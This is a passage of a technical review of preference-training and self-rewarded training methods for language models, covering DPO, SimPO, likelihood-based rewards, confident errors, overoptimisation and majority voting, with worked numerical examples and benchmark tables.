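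The offset can give an earlier warning of collapse. In seven of nine collapsing runs, the token that eventually took over was already among the eight that the offset raised most, in one case 1,200 steps beforehand. Li and colleagues found this by examining finished runs, so nobody has yet shown that the offset can predict collapse during training. None of these measures detects confident factual errors, which need separate tests.

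| What to log | Warning sign | Likely problem | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average log-likelihood of chosen answers | Keeps falling below its starting value | Likelihood displacement | Lower the learning rate, then add a small supervised term or remove pairs with very similar answers |
| Average log-likelihood of rejected answers | Falls by many nats per token | Squeezing, or a growing offset | Stop earlier; check that β is not far below 2 |
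| Margin between the two rewards | Keeps growing after held-out accuracy has levelled off | Too much training | Compare samples from earlier checkpoints |
| Length of generated answers | Nearly empty answers, or many that reach the length limit | Length bias in the pairs, or early collapse | Compare chosen and rejected lengths in the data |
| Repetition in generated answers | One token or word stem recurs across unrelated prompts | Vocabulary collapse | Return to an earlier checkpoint and inspect the tokens that the offset raises most |
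| KL divergence from the starting model, on the policy's own answers | Rises quickly, even without repetition | Diffuse degradation | Read the samples; use fewer passes over the data or a lower learning rate |
| Refusals on a fixed set of unsafe prompts | Fall during training | Catastrophic displacement | Remove pairs in which both answers refuse or both comply |

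## How well a model's likelihood predicts human judgement

A preference-trained model can show none of these warning signs and still give high probability to answers people would reject. How often this happens depends on how closely likelihood follows human judgement. Published measurements show that the two are only loosely related, both before and after preference training.

### Ranking accuracy before and after preference training

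Chen and colleagues measured ranking accuracy in ten pretrained or supervised models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 7B. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the chosen answer is at least as probable as the rejected one. It was rarely high on the public datasets they used, except on one synthetic dataset. Further supervised training on the chosen answers did not raise accuracy significantly, unsurprisingly, because such training contains no information about which answers are worse.

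The table compares the scores of the four preference-tuned models mentioned earlier, calculated from average log-likelihoods, with an ideal accuracy. The ideal is the accuracy a model would reach after perfect training on the exact shares of raters who preferred each answer. The table gives its median over several values of β.

| Model | Measured (%) | Ideal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 54 | 98 |
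| Tulu 2 7B | 53 | 97 |
| Gemma 7B | 54 | 73 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53 | 97 |

The ideal is a very strict standard, since most datasets record a single rater's choice. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) points out that disagreement between annotators limits accuracy on older human-labelled test sets to between 60 and 70 per cent. If a similar limit applies here, the four models' accuracy is still closer to chance than to that limit.

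Chen and colleagues also tracked individual pairs while they trained Pythia 2.8B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data. When validation loss was lowest, training had corrected fewer than 10 per cent of the pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. It had mostly widened the margin on pairs already ranked correctly.

They prove that a pair is in the right order only once its DPO loss has fallen to

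−log σ(βc), where c = log π_ref(y⁻|x) − log π_ref(y⁺|x)

For the worked pair, c is 13, so with β = 0.1 the loss has to fall from 0.69 to 0.24 to correct the order. If c were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007. The average loss can therefore fall substantially while most wrongly ordered pairs stay in the wrong order.

SimPO doesn't have this obstacle. With γ = 1, the two averages are in the right order whenever the pair's loss is below 1.31, whatever the original model's probabilities were. In the Llama 3 run by Li and colleagues, SimPO reached 67 per cent on held-out pairs, well above the figures in the table, although the data were different.

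### Scoring DPO models without their reference

RewardBench tests reward models on pairs of answers in which people have verified that one is better, often because the other contains a bug or a false statement. A reward model is correct on a pair if it scores the better answer higher. Lambert and colleagues scored DPO models by their implicit reward. The table gives accuracy (%) for two explicit reward models, which output a score directly, and two DPO models.

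| Model | Reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Older test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM (Llama 3 8B) | Explicit | 96.9 | 76.8 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 74.3 |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Explicit | 96.9 | 58.1 | 87.1 | 77.0 | 75.3 |
| Nous-Hermes-2-Mistral-7B-DPO | Implicit | 92.2 | 60.5 | 82.3 | 73.8 | 55.5 |
| Tulu 2 DPO 70B | Implicit | 97.5 | 60.5 | 83.9 | 74.1 | 52.8 |

The two Mistral models are within 5 points of each other on the first four categories. On the older test sets, which come from human preference collections, the DPO model is 20 points behind and is barely more accurate than guessing. The developers of the explicit models may have used training data closer to those test sets, which could explain some of the gap.

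Lambert and colleagues then scored ten DPO models without their reference models and found "clear reductions in performance". The worked pair shows how this can happen, since DPO's reward ranks it correctly but the policy's own likelihood does not. DPO trains the change in likelihood from the reference model, so a score without the reference also reflects how likely each response already was under the reference model.

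This result is strong evidence against using a DPO model's raw likelihood as a measure of quality, but much weaker evidence against SimPO, which trains the policy's average log-likelihood directly.

Explicit reward models do not always rank answers better. DPO models outperformed explicit classifiers on *RM-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of subtle differences in content and style. The test was hard for every kind of model. A reward model with 340 billion parameters reached only 69.5 per cent accuracy, and a leading classifier fell to 46.6 per cent when the style of the answers was misleading.

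### Why implicit rewards generalise worse to new wording

An explicit and an implicit reward model can start from the same language model and train on the same pairs with the same loss. The explicit model scores an answer with a linear head, a set of weights that turns the hidden state at the end of the answer into a single number, while the implicit model uses DPO's log-ratio. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) investigates why the implicit model often ranks unseen answers less accurately.

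Razin and colleagues first tested an explanation from earlier work. Raising an answer's implicit reward makes the model more likely to write that answer, so the model might have to learn to produce correct answers in order to recognise them. That would be a handicap on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. They proved that a model can recognise correct answers without learning to produce them. An implicit reward can separate every correct answer from every incorrect one by a margin δ while the probability of producing a correct answer grows by a factor of at most e^(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the factor is 148, so a model that originally succeeded once in a billion attempts would still need nearly seven million.

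An experiment with Pythia 1B confirmed the result. The task was to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. On unseen networks, the implicit reward model picked the valid route in 99.3 per cent of pairs, and the explicit reward model did so in 98.0 per cent. When the implicit model generated routes itself, it produced no valid ones, even for networks from its training set.

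Razin and colleagues support the explanation that implicit rewards depend more heavily than explicit ones on the exact tokens of an answer. In an invented example, "Yes" is the chosen answer, "No" is the rejected one, and "Sure" is a paraphrase that doesn't appear in training. One training step raises the implicit model's logit for "Yes" by 0.5 and lowers its logit for "No" by 0.5. The explicit model's hidden states are (1, 0.2) for "Yes", (0.9, 0.3) for "Sure" and (−1, 0.1) for "No". One step adds half the difference between the "Yes" and "No" states to the weights of its head.

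| Answer | Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-likelihood | Change in explicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.50 | 0.66 | +0.28 | +1.01 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.24 | −0.22 | +0.92 |
| No | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.72 | −1.00 |

The explicit reward of "Sure" rises almost as much as that of "Yes" because their hidden states are similar, but the log-likelihood of "Sure" falls because the three tokens compete for the same probability. In a real model, words with similar meanings often have similar output vectors, so "Sure" can share some of the gain. But Razin and colleagues show that raising one answer's implicit reward can leave a paraphrase's implicit reward unchanged or lower it.

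The comparison of explicit and implicit reward models used six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, each trained on UltraFeedback with three seeds. The explicit models tended to be more accurate on ordinary test pairs and on versions with paraphrased or translated answers. The implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code, so they have more trouble with new wording than with new subjects. Their sensitivity to exact tokens may help when two answers differ in only a few words, which could explain part of the RM-Bench result.

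The implicit rewards in these experiments included a reference model, but its log-likelihood for a given answer stays constant during training, so the reward for that answer changes only when the policy's log-likelihood does. SimPO also trains the policy's log-likelihood, divided by the answer's length. The mechanism should therefore apply to SimPO too, although this is inferred rather than measured.

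Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* that the problem is what training makes the log-ratio represent, not the log-ratio itself. The usual loss constrains only the total of the token scores for a complete answer. Scores of 1 and 0 give the same total as −2 and 3, so individual scores can be badly wrong even if the total is right. Their method instead trains the average log-ratio after every token to indicate whether the answer will end up correct.

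With a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters, this method raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed errors and false alarms) for locating errors in reasoning to 39.1, from 27.8 with a DPO reward. Accuracy at selecting the best of several complete answers rose only from 25.1 to 28.1 per cent. The method therefore mainly improves the scoring of partial answers, and these results do not show whether it also handles paraphrases better.

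### What likelihood favours and what it cannot measure

A model divides its probability among all the ways of expressing an idea, and common phrasing gets the largest share. An accurate explanation in unusual words can therefore have a lower likelihood than a vague one made of stock phrases.

Repetition can also raise the average log-likelihood, because text becomes easier to predict once it has appeared before. Suppose a ten-token sentence appears three times, with an average log-likelihood per token of −1.5 the first time, −0.3 the second and −0.1 the third. The average over all 30 tokens is −0.63, well above the −1.5 for the single sentence, although the summed log-likelihood falls from −15 to −19. Length normalisation therefore corrects the bias against long answers but rewards predictable padding. In SimPO, the preference labels can counteract this if the pairs include repetitive answers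 labelled as worse.

Likelihood depends only on the text of the prompt and the answer. It doesn't measure whether the answer is true, what someone might do with dangerous instructions, or whether the reader learned anything. Unless the prompt identifies who is asking, an explanation has the same likelihood for a beginner as for an expert. Likelihood can still correlate with truth, because a model often assigns low probability to every possible answer when it hasn't learned the right one. Post-training appears to weaken that correlation.

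### Confident false answers

*The Alignment Paradox* (September 2026) compares five pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions on 22,267 factual questions. It counts a false answer as a confident error if its typical token probability is at least 0.95. This is equivalent to an average log-likelihood of at least −0.05, so such an answer would receive close to the maximum SimPO reward.

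The table gives the number of confident errors. The last two columns, calculated from the paper's counts, show the share of confident answers that were correct.

| Model | Errors, pretrained | Errors, instruction-tuned | Correct, pretrained | Correct, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 97 | 1,366 | 96% | 75% |
| Qwen3 8B | 50 | 1,768 | 97% | 74% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 97% | 89% |
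| Mistral Nemo 12B | 56 | 560 | 97% | 89% |
| Qwen3 14B | 104 | 2,061 | 96% | 77% |

Confident errors became 10 to 35 times as common, but confident correct answers also became more common, so the shares in the table describe the loss of reliability better. Almost all high-likelihood answers from the pretrained models were correct, but in three of the instruction-tuned models about a quarter of such answers were false.

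The size of the effect is uncertain because the paper's tables are inconsistent. The breakdown by dataset lists 1,630 confident errors for the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B and 924 for Qwen3 8B, while the other table lists 1,366 and 1,768. Instruction tuning also lowers Mistral's accuracy in one table and raises it in the other. Confident errors change in the same direction in both tables.

The chat format explains only part of the increase. When the researchers gave three instruction-tuned models the questions as plain text, confident errors were still 4 to 14 times as common as in the pretrained versions. In a separate comparison of one Llama 3.1 model's published training stages, the number of confident errors rose from 63 in the pretrained model to 258 after supervised training, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning with automatic checks. Preference training thus contributed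 to the increase, as did the stages before and after it.

Many of these errors come from strong associations. When asked for the capital of Saskatchewan, which is Regina, one model answered Saskatoon, the province's largest city, with a typical token probability of 0.987. In a sample of 500 confident wrong answers, 44 per cent were closely related to the right answer, and 32 per cent were better-known or more typical examples.

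Sampling again doesn't reliably expose a model's confident errors. At a temperature of 0.7, Mistral repeated 68 per cent of its confident errors unchanged. Agreement between several samples is therefore weak evidence that an answer is true.

### What the paper measured for SimPO

None of the five comparisons isolates the effect of SimPO. The evidence about it comes from one run, in which the researchers trained the instruction-tuned Mistral 7B on 3,000 preference pairs for one epoch. Entropy here means the entropy of the model's distribution over the first answer token, and the first-token margin is the difference between the two highest logits for that token.

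| Model | Confident errors | Accuracy (%) | First-token margin | First-token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 1,615 | 47.8 | 3.61 | 0.91 |
| DPO | 1,641 | 47.1 | 3.92 | 0.80 |
| SimPO | 1,687 | 45.4 | 3.80 | 0.99 |

SimPO increased the number of confident errors by 72, or 4.5 per cent, far less than the 10- to 35-fold increases. Its total is also within DPO's range of 1,595 to 1,701 as β varied from 0.2 to 0.05. The fall in accuracy is clearer, since none of those DPO runs scored below 46.8 per cent. But the learning rate could explain much of that fall if SimPO was trained at the study's standard rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is ten times the rate Meng and colleagues chose for Mistral-Instruct. The paper's description of identical conditions suggests that it was.

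The broader claim, that SimPO has the "identical structural vulnerability", is derived from the fact that SimPO's gradient never reaches zero, so training keeps favouring the chosen answer whether or not it is true. This is correct for the training pairs, but the derivation doesn't show how much more confident the model will become in a false answer to an unrelated question.

The measurements only partly fit the proposed mechanism. According to the paper, preference training widens the first-token margin and reduces entropy, which makes errors more confident. SimPO increased entropy and widened the margin less than DPO did. The paper also presents the run as confirmation that a reference model has a stabilising role, but one run with each loss can't separate the effect of the reference from those of length normalisation, the margin and the learning rate.

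### Overoptimisation

Any proxy reward can be written as true quality plus an error, so choosing answers with a high proxy reward selects for both high quality and large positive error. If quality and error are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread, an answer that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better in quality, and the other 2 points are error. Quality still improves in this case, but by less than the proxy reward. It begins to fall when training moves the policy towards answers unlike those on which the proxy and quality agreed.

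Gao, Schulman and Hilton described the result in 2022 with a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the change in the gold score under reinforcement learning is approximately

d × (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the data. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. With invented values of a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, the peak comes at d = 7.4, a KL divergence of about 55 nats, and the gain is 1.5. At d = 20, or about 400 nats, the whole gain has disappeared.

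This is the curve that, as noted earlier, also fitted DPO and its relatives in the 2024 study of direct methods.

Chen and colleagues found that within a single epoch of DPO on Pythia 2.8B, the win rate began to fall while ranking accuracy kept rising. The loss on test pairs was still falling at that point, so ordinary checks for overfitting would have missed the drop in win rate.

Chen and colleagues also multiplied the reference term in the loss by factors from 0 to 2. At 0, the loss has no reference model and is the same as CPO's preference term. Ranking accuracy and win rate moved together more closely when the reference term had more weight. They suggest that widening the margin too far damages writing ability acquired in pretraining. SimPO showed the same reversal at large values of γ and after three times the normal training.

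### The case for ranking well on the training distribution

A defender of SimPO can accept most of these findings, because the method uses preference labels to change the likelihood and doesn't assume that raw likelihood measures quality. The changed likelihood only has to rank answers like those in the training data. On this view, the low ranking accuracy of untrained models is the reason for training them, and nobody intended the reward to handle the paraphrases or translations on which it fails.

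This reply is correct but incomplete. SimPO only compares labelled answers, so a repetitive or false answer labelled as worse will become less likely relative to the better one.

Preference training is meant to improve what a model writes, but a model can rank pairs from the training distribution well and still write bad answers. The model that recognised Hamiltonian cycles ranked unseen pairs almost perfectly but could not write one valid answer. A policy also writes text that appears in no pair, and likelihood displacement can shift probability to such text without affecting the ranking. Chen and colleagues recommend collecting fresh labelled pairs from the policy during training, so that the comparison stays relevant to what the model now writes.

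The defence also depends on the labels. If trainers remove them and reward likelihood itself, an answer such as "Saskatoon" gets a nearly perfect score, and nothing in training lowers its probability.

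## Using likelihood or confidence as the only reward

Self-rewarded training needs prompts but no labelled answers. The model writes several answers to each prompt, a formula scores each one using the model's own probabilities, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. These scores don't measure whether an answer is correct, but training on them can still improve a model whose most likely answers are better than the ones it usually writes.

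### Log-likelihood as the reward

The reward that Huang and colleagues study is log π_base(y|x), the answer's log-likelihood under the frozen original model. To find likely answers for fine-tuning, SFT-Sharpening samples N answers to each prompt and keeps the likeliest. RLHF-Sharpening maximises

average log π_base(y|x) − β × KL(π ‖ π_base)

DPO starts from the same kind of objective, so the earlier formula for the best policy applies here too:

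π_opt(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) · exp( log π_base(y|x) / β ) = π_base(y|x)^(1 + 1/β)

Suppose the model gives three possible answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With β = 1 the power is 2, and the squares are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04. Dividing each by their total, 0.38, gives 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11. A smaller β sharpens more:

| β | Power | First answer | Second answer | Third answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
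| Before training | 1 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.78 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.996 | 0.004 | below 0.001 |

Training with β = 1 raises the model's accuracy on this prompt from 50 to 66 per cent if the first answer is right, but lowers it from 30 to 24 per cent if the second is right. No value of β changes the order of the answers by probability.

Average accuracy can rise even if the model gets worse on most prompts. Suppose the three answers to every prompt have these probabilities, and the first answer is right on 40 per cent of prompts and the second on the other 60 per cent. Training with β = 0.1 raises average accuracy from 38 to 40 per cent, but the model now almost never gives the right answer on the prompts where the second answer is right.

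Sharpening favours likely whole answers, whereas sampling at a low temperature favours likely tokens one at a time. In the earlier example of greedy decoding, the best answer starting with A has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30, and the best one starting with B has a probability of 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. Sharpening therefore favours the answer starting with B, even though a low temperature favours A as the first token. Huang and colleagues prove that greedy decoding finds the most likely answer if that answer's probability exceeds one half.

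Many later methods compute the reward with the current policy instead of the frozen model. If the reward is the policy's own log-likelihood, which is the entropy bonus of the maximum-entropy derivation with its sign reversed, the objective becomes

(1 − β) × average log π(y|x) + β × average log π_base(y|x)

For any β below 1, this is highest when the policy puts all its probability on the most likely answer. With β = 0.5, that answer's probability reaches 0.78 with the frozen reward and 1 with the moving reward. The KL penalty therefore limits sharpening only if the reward stays fixed or β is large.

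### Coverage and the other conditions

Fine-tuning on the likeliest of N samples works only if the likeliest answer appears among them. Huang and colleagues measure this with a coverage coefficient, where y* is the original model's likeliest answer:

C_cov = average over prompts of 1 / π_base(y*|x)

If y* has a probability of 0.05 on every prompt, the coefficient is 20, and 50 samples all miss y* only 8 per cent of the time. At a probability of 0.01, the coefficient is 100, and they all miss it 61 per cent of the time.

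By their theorem, SFT-Sharpening succeeds on all but a fraction ε of prompts if N grows in proportion to C_cov/ε, given enough prompts and a model able to represent the sharpened distribution. In the worst case, any method that only samples answers and looks up their likelihoods needs a number of samples at least proportional to C_cov.

The strict condition is unrealistic for long answers. A 200-token solution with an average log-likelihood of −0.3 per token has a probability of about 10⁻²⁶, so no training run will sample it twice. Huang and colleagues therefore also give versions of their theorems in which an answer counts if it is almost as likely as the most likely one.

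RLHF-Sharpening compares only two answers per prompt, but its theorem requires the most likely answer to be more probable than every other by some minimum factor. Suppose the top two answers have probabilities of 0.41 and 0.40. With β = 1, training raises their ratio only from 1.025 to 1.05, and a ratio of 9 to 1 would require a β of about 0.011. SFT-Sharpening avoids this problem because it keeps only the more likely answer whenever both appear in the sample.

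Reinforcement learning may have an advantage because a bonus for exploring unfamiliar answers can remove the dependence on coverage. Huang and colleagues prove this for models with a suitable structure. Their example is a simple linear model, and they did not test the algorithm on language models.

These theorems guarantee that training will find likely answers, but not that those answers will be correct. In every combination of model and task that Huang and colleagues examined, correct answers tended to have higher log-likelihoods than incorrect ones. But choosing the likeliest answer from a larger sample sometimes lowered accuracy. One cause was that the likelihoods of weak models, such as Llama 3.2 3B on some tasks, were a poor guide to correctness. Another was that the likeliest answers could be too short to contain the necessary reasoning, as those from GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct often were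 on GSM8K.

They then trained two models with SFT-Sharpening, using 50 samples per prompt. The gains are relative to the original model's accuracy with greedy decoding.

| Model | Task | Relative gain in accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Mini | MATH (competition problems) | 19.2 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | ProntoQA (logic) | 12.5 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini | GSM8K | 1.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MATH | 8.9 |

These figures are probably close to the best case, because Huang and colleagues chose combinations in which picking the likeliest sample had already worked well, and they report the best checkpoint of each run. Mistral's accuracy dropped sharply at first and took about 90 per cent of the training steps to recover.

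### Intuitor: self-certainty as the reward

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Without External Rewards*, use a different measure of confidence. Their method, Intuitor, takes an existing reinforcement-learning algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), and changes only the reward. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt with one another, and usually rewards those that match a known solution. One Intuitor update has four steps:

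1. The policy writes seven answers to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. The trainer computes each answer's self-certainty under the current policy.
3. Within each group of seven, the trainer subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
4. The update raises the probability of tokens in answers with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. It limits the size of each change and adds a KL penalty with a weight of 0.005.

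Self-certainty measures how far the policy's next-token distributions lie from uniform. If p_t is the distribution at position t, U the uniform distribution and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, then

self-certainty(y) = (1/|y|) Σ_t KL(U ‖ p_t) = −(1/(|y|·V)) Σ_t Σ_j log( V · p_t(j) )

The inner sum runs over every token j in the vocabulary, including those the policy did not generate. The table gives the score at one position for a four-token vocabulary, with the entropy of the same distribution for comparison.

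| Next-token distribution | Self-certainty | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.12 | 1.28 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| 0.7, 0.28, 0.019, 0.001 | 1.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 2.08 | 0.17 |

The top token has a probability of 0.7 in both the third and fourth rows, but self-certainty is four times as high in the fourth because the policy gives two of the tokens almost no probability. Self-certainty has no upper limit, since it keeps growing as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero, whereas entropy can't fall below zero.

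Suppose the policy writes three answers of two tokens each. The first answer's tokens have scores of 0.43 and 2.08, which average 1.25. The second answer's have 0.43 and 1.74, averaging 1.08, and the third's have 0.43 and 0.12, averaging 0.28. The group mean is 0.87 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantages are 0.90, 0.50 and −1.40. Training makes the first two answers more likely and the third less likely, whichever is correct.

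The distribution at the first position depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for every answer in a group. An answer scores well when its earlier text makes the policy confident about what comes next. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this encourages detailed reasoning, because each worked step makes the next one easier to predict.

In the main comparison, Qwen2.5-3B was trained on the 7,500 training problems in MATH. The second row of the table is GRPO with verified answers, and the third is GRPO with a majority vote among the policy's own answers. Scores are accuracy (%), except on AlpacaEval 2, where they are length-controlled win rates.

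| Reward | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 | 3.7 |
| Verified answers | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 | 6.9 |
| Majority vote | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 | 6.2 |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 | 7.1 |

According to the paper's abstract, Intuitor matches GRPO in mathematics. On this model it scores 2 to 3 points lower, although it achieves most of the gain without seeing any solutions. On Qwen2.5-7B, it matches training with verified answers on MATH500 (75.0 per cent) and beats it on GSM8K (87.3 per cent compared with 82.9).

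Intuitor's lead over GRPO on the two code benchmarks is less certain. Its LiveCodeBench accuracy was 15.3 per cent with a KL weight of 0.005, but 8.1 per cent with no KL penalty and 9.0 per cent with a weight of 0.0001, both slightly below the untrained model. GRPO and Intuitor used the same hyperparameters without separate tuning, so part of the gap may reflect how well those settings suited each reward.

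Much of the improvement may come from learning to answer in the expected format. Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B often produced repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2 per cent on GSM8K; afterwards it scored 71.1 per cent. Qwen3-14B started at 48.0 per cent on GSM8K but 79.4 per cent on MATH500, which is the harder test. A lack of mathematical knowledge can't explain that pattern, so the model's rise to 86.4 per cent on GSM8K after training probably comes mostly from a change in how it responds to the prompt.

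Models that had fewer formatting problems to begin with improved less. With Intuitor, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct went from 68.8 to 72.3 per cent on GSM8K and from 43.6 to 47.6 on MATH. OLMo-2 7B, whose training data is public, went from 69.1 to 71.0 on GSM8K and from 30.2 to 37.2 on MATH. Random rewards made Qwen2.5-3B much worse in the same set-up, so training alone does not explain the gains. The method also needs a model with some initial ability, as it failed to raise the base Llama 3.2 3B from near-zero accuracy on MATH.

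Self-certainty gave faster progress at first. After ten updates, Qwen2.5-3B reached 81.1 per cent on GSM8K with Intuitor and 75.8 per cent with verified answers. A likely reason is that when a group's answers are all right or all wrong, a right-or-wrong reward is the same for each of them and the group produces no advantages, whereas self-certainty scores almost always differ.

This suggests using confidence as a warm-up before training on verified answers. One epoch of Intuitor followed by one of GRPO reached 67.2 per cent on MATH500, compared with 64.4 for two epochs of GRPO. The difference is 14 of the 500 problems, so it could be due to chance. Averaging the two methods' advantages in a single run did not improve on GRPO alone.

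### Entropy minimisation

Entropy minimisation is closely related and uses the last column of the four-token table. *Explore Briefly, Then Decide* (2025) summarises three versions that Agarwal and colleagues introduced in 2025. EM-FT uses entropy as an ordinary training loss on the model's own outputs. EM-RL uses negative entropy as a reinforcement-learning reward. EM-INF reduces entropy while the model generates an answer, without changing the model's parameters.

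For example, if four tokens have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 1.28. In the loss version, gradient descent raises the logit of each token whose probability exceeds e^(−1.28) = 0.28 and lowers the other logits. One step of size 1 changes the probabilities to 0.44, 0.29, 0.18 and 0.09, so only the top token becomes more likely.

*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) lists two rewards under EM-RL: the negative entropy averaged over positions, and the answer's average log-likelihood. SimPO also uses the average log-likelihood, but with preference labels. EM-RL has no such labels, so it raises the average log-likelihood of whichever answers already score highest.

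*Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports gains with an entropy reward across several model families and five benchmarks. The largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math models that scored at or near zero before training because they struggled to follow instructions, so these gains may again reflect better formatting. The paper also finds that confidence correlates best with accuracy when measured over the last few tokens of the answer, where a solution usually states its result.

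According to *Explore Briefly, Then Decide*, ten training steps on a single unlabelled prompt improved a model more than rule-based reinforcement learning on thousands of examples. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) studies this one-prompt setup. Ten steps on one problem can't teach a model much mathematics, so the result fits the view that these methods bring out abilities the model already has.

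He et al. tested this more directly by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, with average log-likelihood as the reward. In 22 cases, training only made the model more confident, without changing whether its greedy answer was right. The greedy answer went from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. These changes are compatible with sharpening, because greedy decoding doesn't always pick the answer that the reward favours.

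Zhao and colleagues found that entropy minimisation and Intuitor reached similar peak performance on Qwen2.5-3B, but performance with entropy minimisation then declined steadily.

### Majority voting

Majority voting rewards agreement between answers rather than the probability of a single answer. *TTRL* (2025) samples 64 answers to an unlabelled problem and treats the most frequent final result as correct. It then trains on 32 of the answers, rewarding those that reach this result.

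Voting can favour a different result from likelihood because it adds up all the ways of reaching each result. Suppose the policy can reach the result 12 by eight derivations, each with a probability of 0.05, and 15 by a single derivation with a probability of 0.10. Log-likelihood rewards 15 because the most likely whole answer ends in it, but a vote rewards 12 because sampled answers end in 12 four times as often. In tests by Huang and colleagues, choosing answers by vote generally gave larger gains than choosing them by raw log-likelihood.

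The effect on the policy is still a form of sharpening. If p is the total probability of answers with the winning result, He and colleagues show that the best policy for that reward and a KL weight β gives them

p · e^(1/β) / ( p · e^(1/β) + 1 − p )

With β = 1 and initial probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, this gives 0.73, 0.16 and 0.11. The winner gains, and the ratio between the other two stays the same. If the same result keeps winning and each update makes progress, its probability converges to 1. He and colleagues trained on four problems separately, sampling 1,024 answers each time. The winning results started with shares of 7 to 15 per cent and reached 98.5 to 99.8 per cent within 50 steps.

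Voting requires final answers that a program can extract and compare, so it suits mathematics better than essays. When a problem has several correct answers, voting rewards only the most common one. *MS-TTRL* (2026) addresses this case and notes that most methods of this kind still depend on how often an answer appears.

Sampling more answers corrects only part of the error in a vote. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish the chance variation of a small sample from the bias that remains when the policy's most common result is wrong. If 45 per cent of all possible samples give 15 and 40 per cent give the correct 12, a larger sample makes 15 more likely to win the vote. Wang and colleagues conclude that detecting this bias generally requires outside supervision. Their method reduces the harm from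 chance variation by making more cautious updates on prompts where the vote is unreliable, and it trains with DPO instead of GRPO.

### Preference pairs that the model ranks itself

Any of these scores can replace a reward model when picking the best and worst of several samples for DPO or SimPO. The effect depends on which score ranks the answers.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, use the implicit reward of a model that has already had DPO training. Each round of their method, DICE, starts by sampling answers from the current policy. The score of an answer is

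β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − α|y|

where |y| is here the answer's length in characters. Without the length penalty, chosen answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones. The trainer sets α to bring this average close to zero, and a value of 0.023 reduced it to −21. The new pairs are then mixed with some of the original preference data, and another round of DPO follows, with the current policy as its reference model.

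DICE raised the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 8.0 points for a Zephyr model and 9.4 points for a Llama 3 model. The first round of DPO used labelled pairs, and DICE reuses about 10,000 of them, although the paper describes the method as alignment without external feedback. Its reward therefore contains information from labels, unlike the likelihood of an untuned model. The two rewards can rank answers differently. On the worked pair from the SimPO section, DPO's reward favours the 20-token answer, while average log-likelihood favours the 10-token one.

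Suppose the trainer instead ranks answers by the policy's own average log-likelihood and trains with SimPO. SimPO's reward is this average multiplied by β, so the chosen answer already has the higher reward in every pair. In the worked pair, this swaps the labels. With β = 2 and γ = 1, the reward gap is 0.2 and the loss is 1.17, as before, and the gradient weight is σ(1 − 0.2) = 0.69.

The loss is high even though the policy's order already matches the label, because the gap is smaller than the target margin. Training widens the gap from 0.1 nats towards 0.5 nats and beyond. With the original label, SimPO would have pushed in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.77. When the policy ranks the pair itself, SimPO never pushes it to reverse its order. For the same reason, the logged accuracy starts at 100 per cent and does not measure quality.

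Self-ranking can still change which answers the policy produces. Suppose a 20-token answer has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token and a 10-token answer has an average of −0.8. The longer answer is less likely to be sampled because its total is −10, compared with −8 for the shorter one. If training moves the averages to −0.4 and −1.0, the totals become −8 and −10, and the longer answer becomes the more likely of the two. Because answers share parameters, training can also change the order of answers outside the training pairs, but neither effect adds information about which answer is better.

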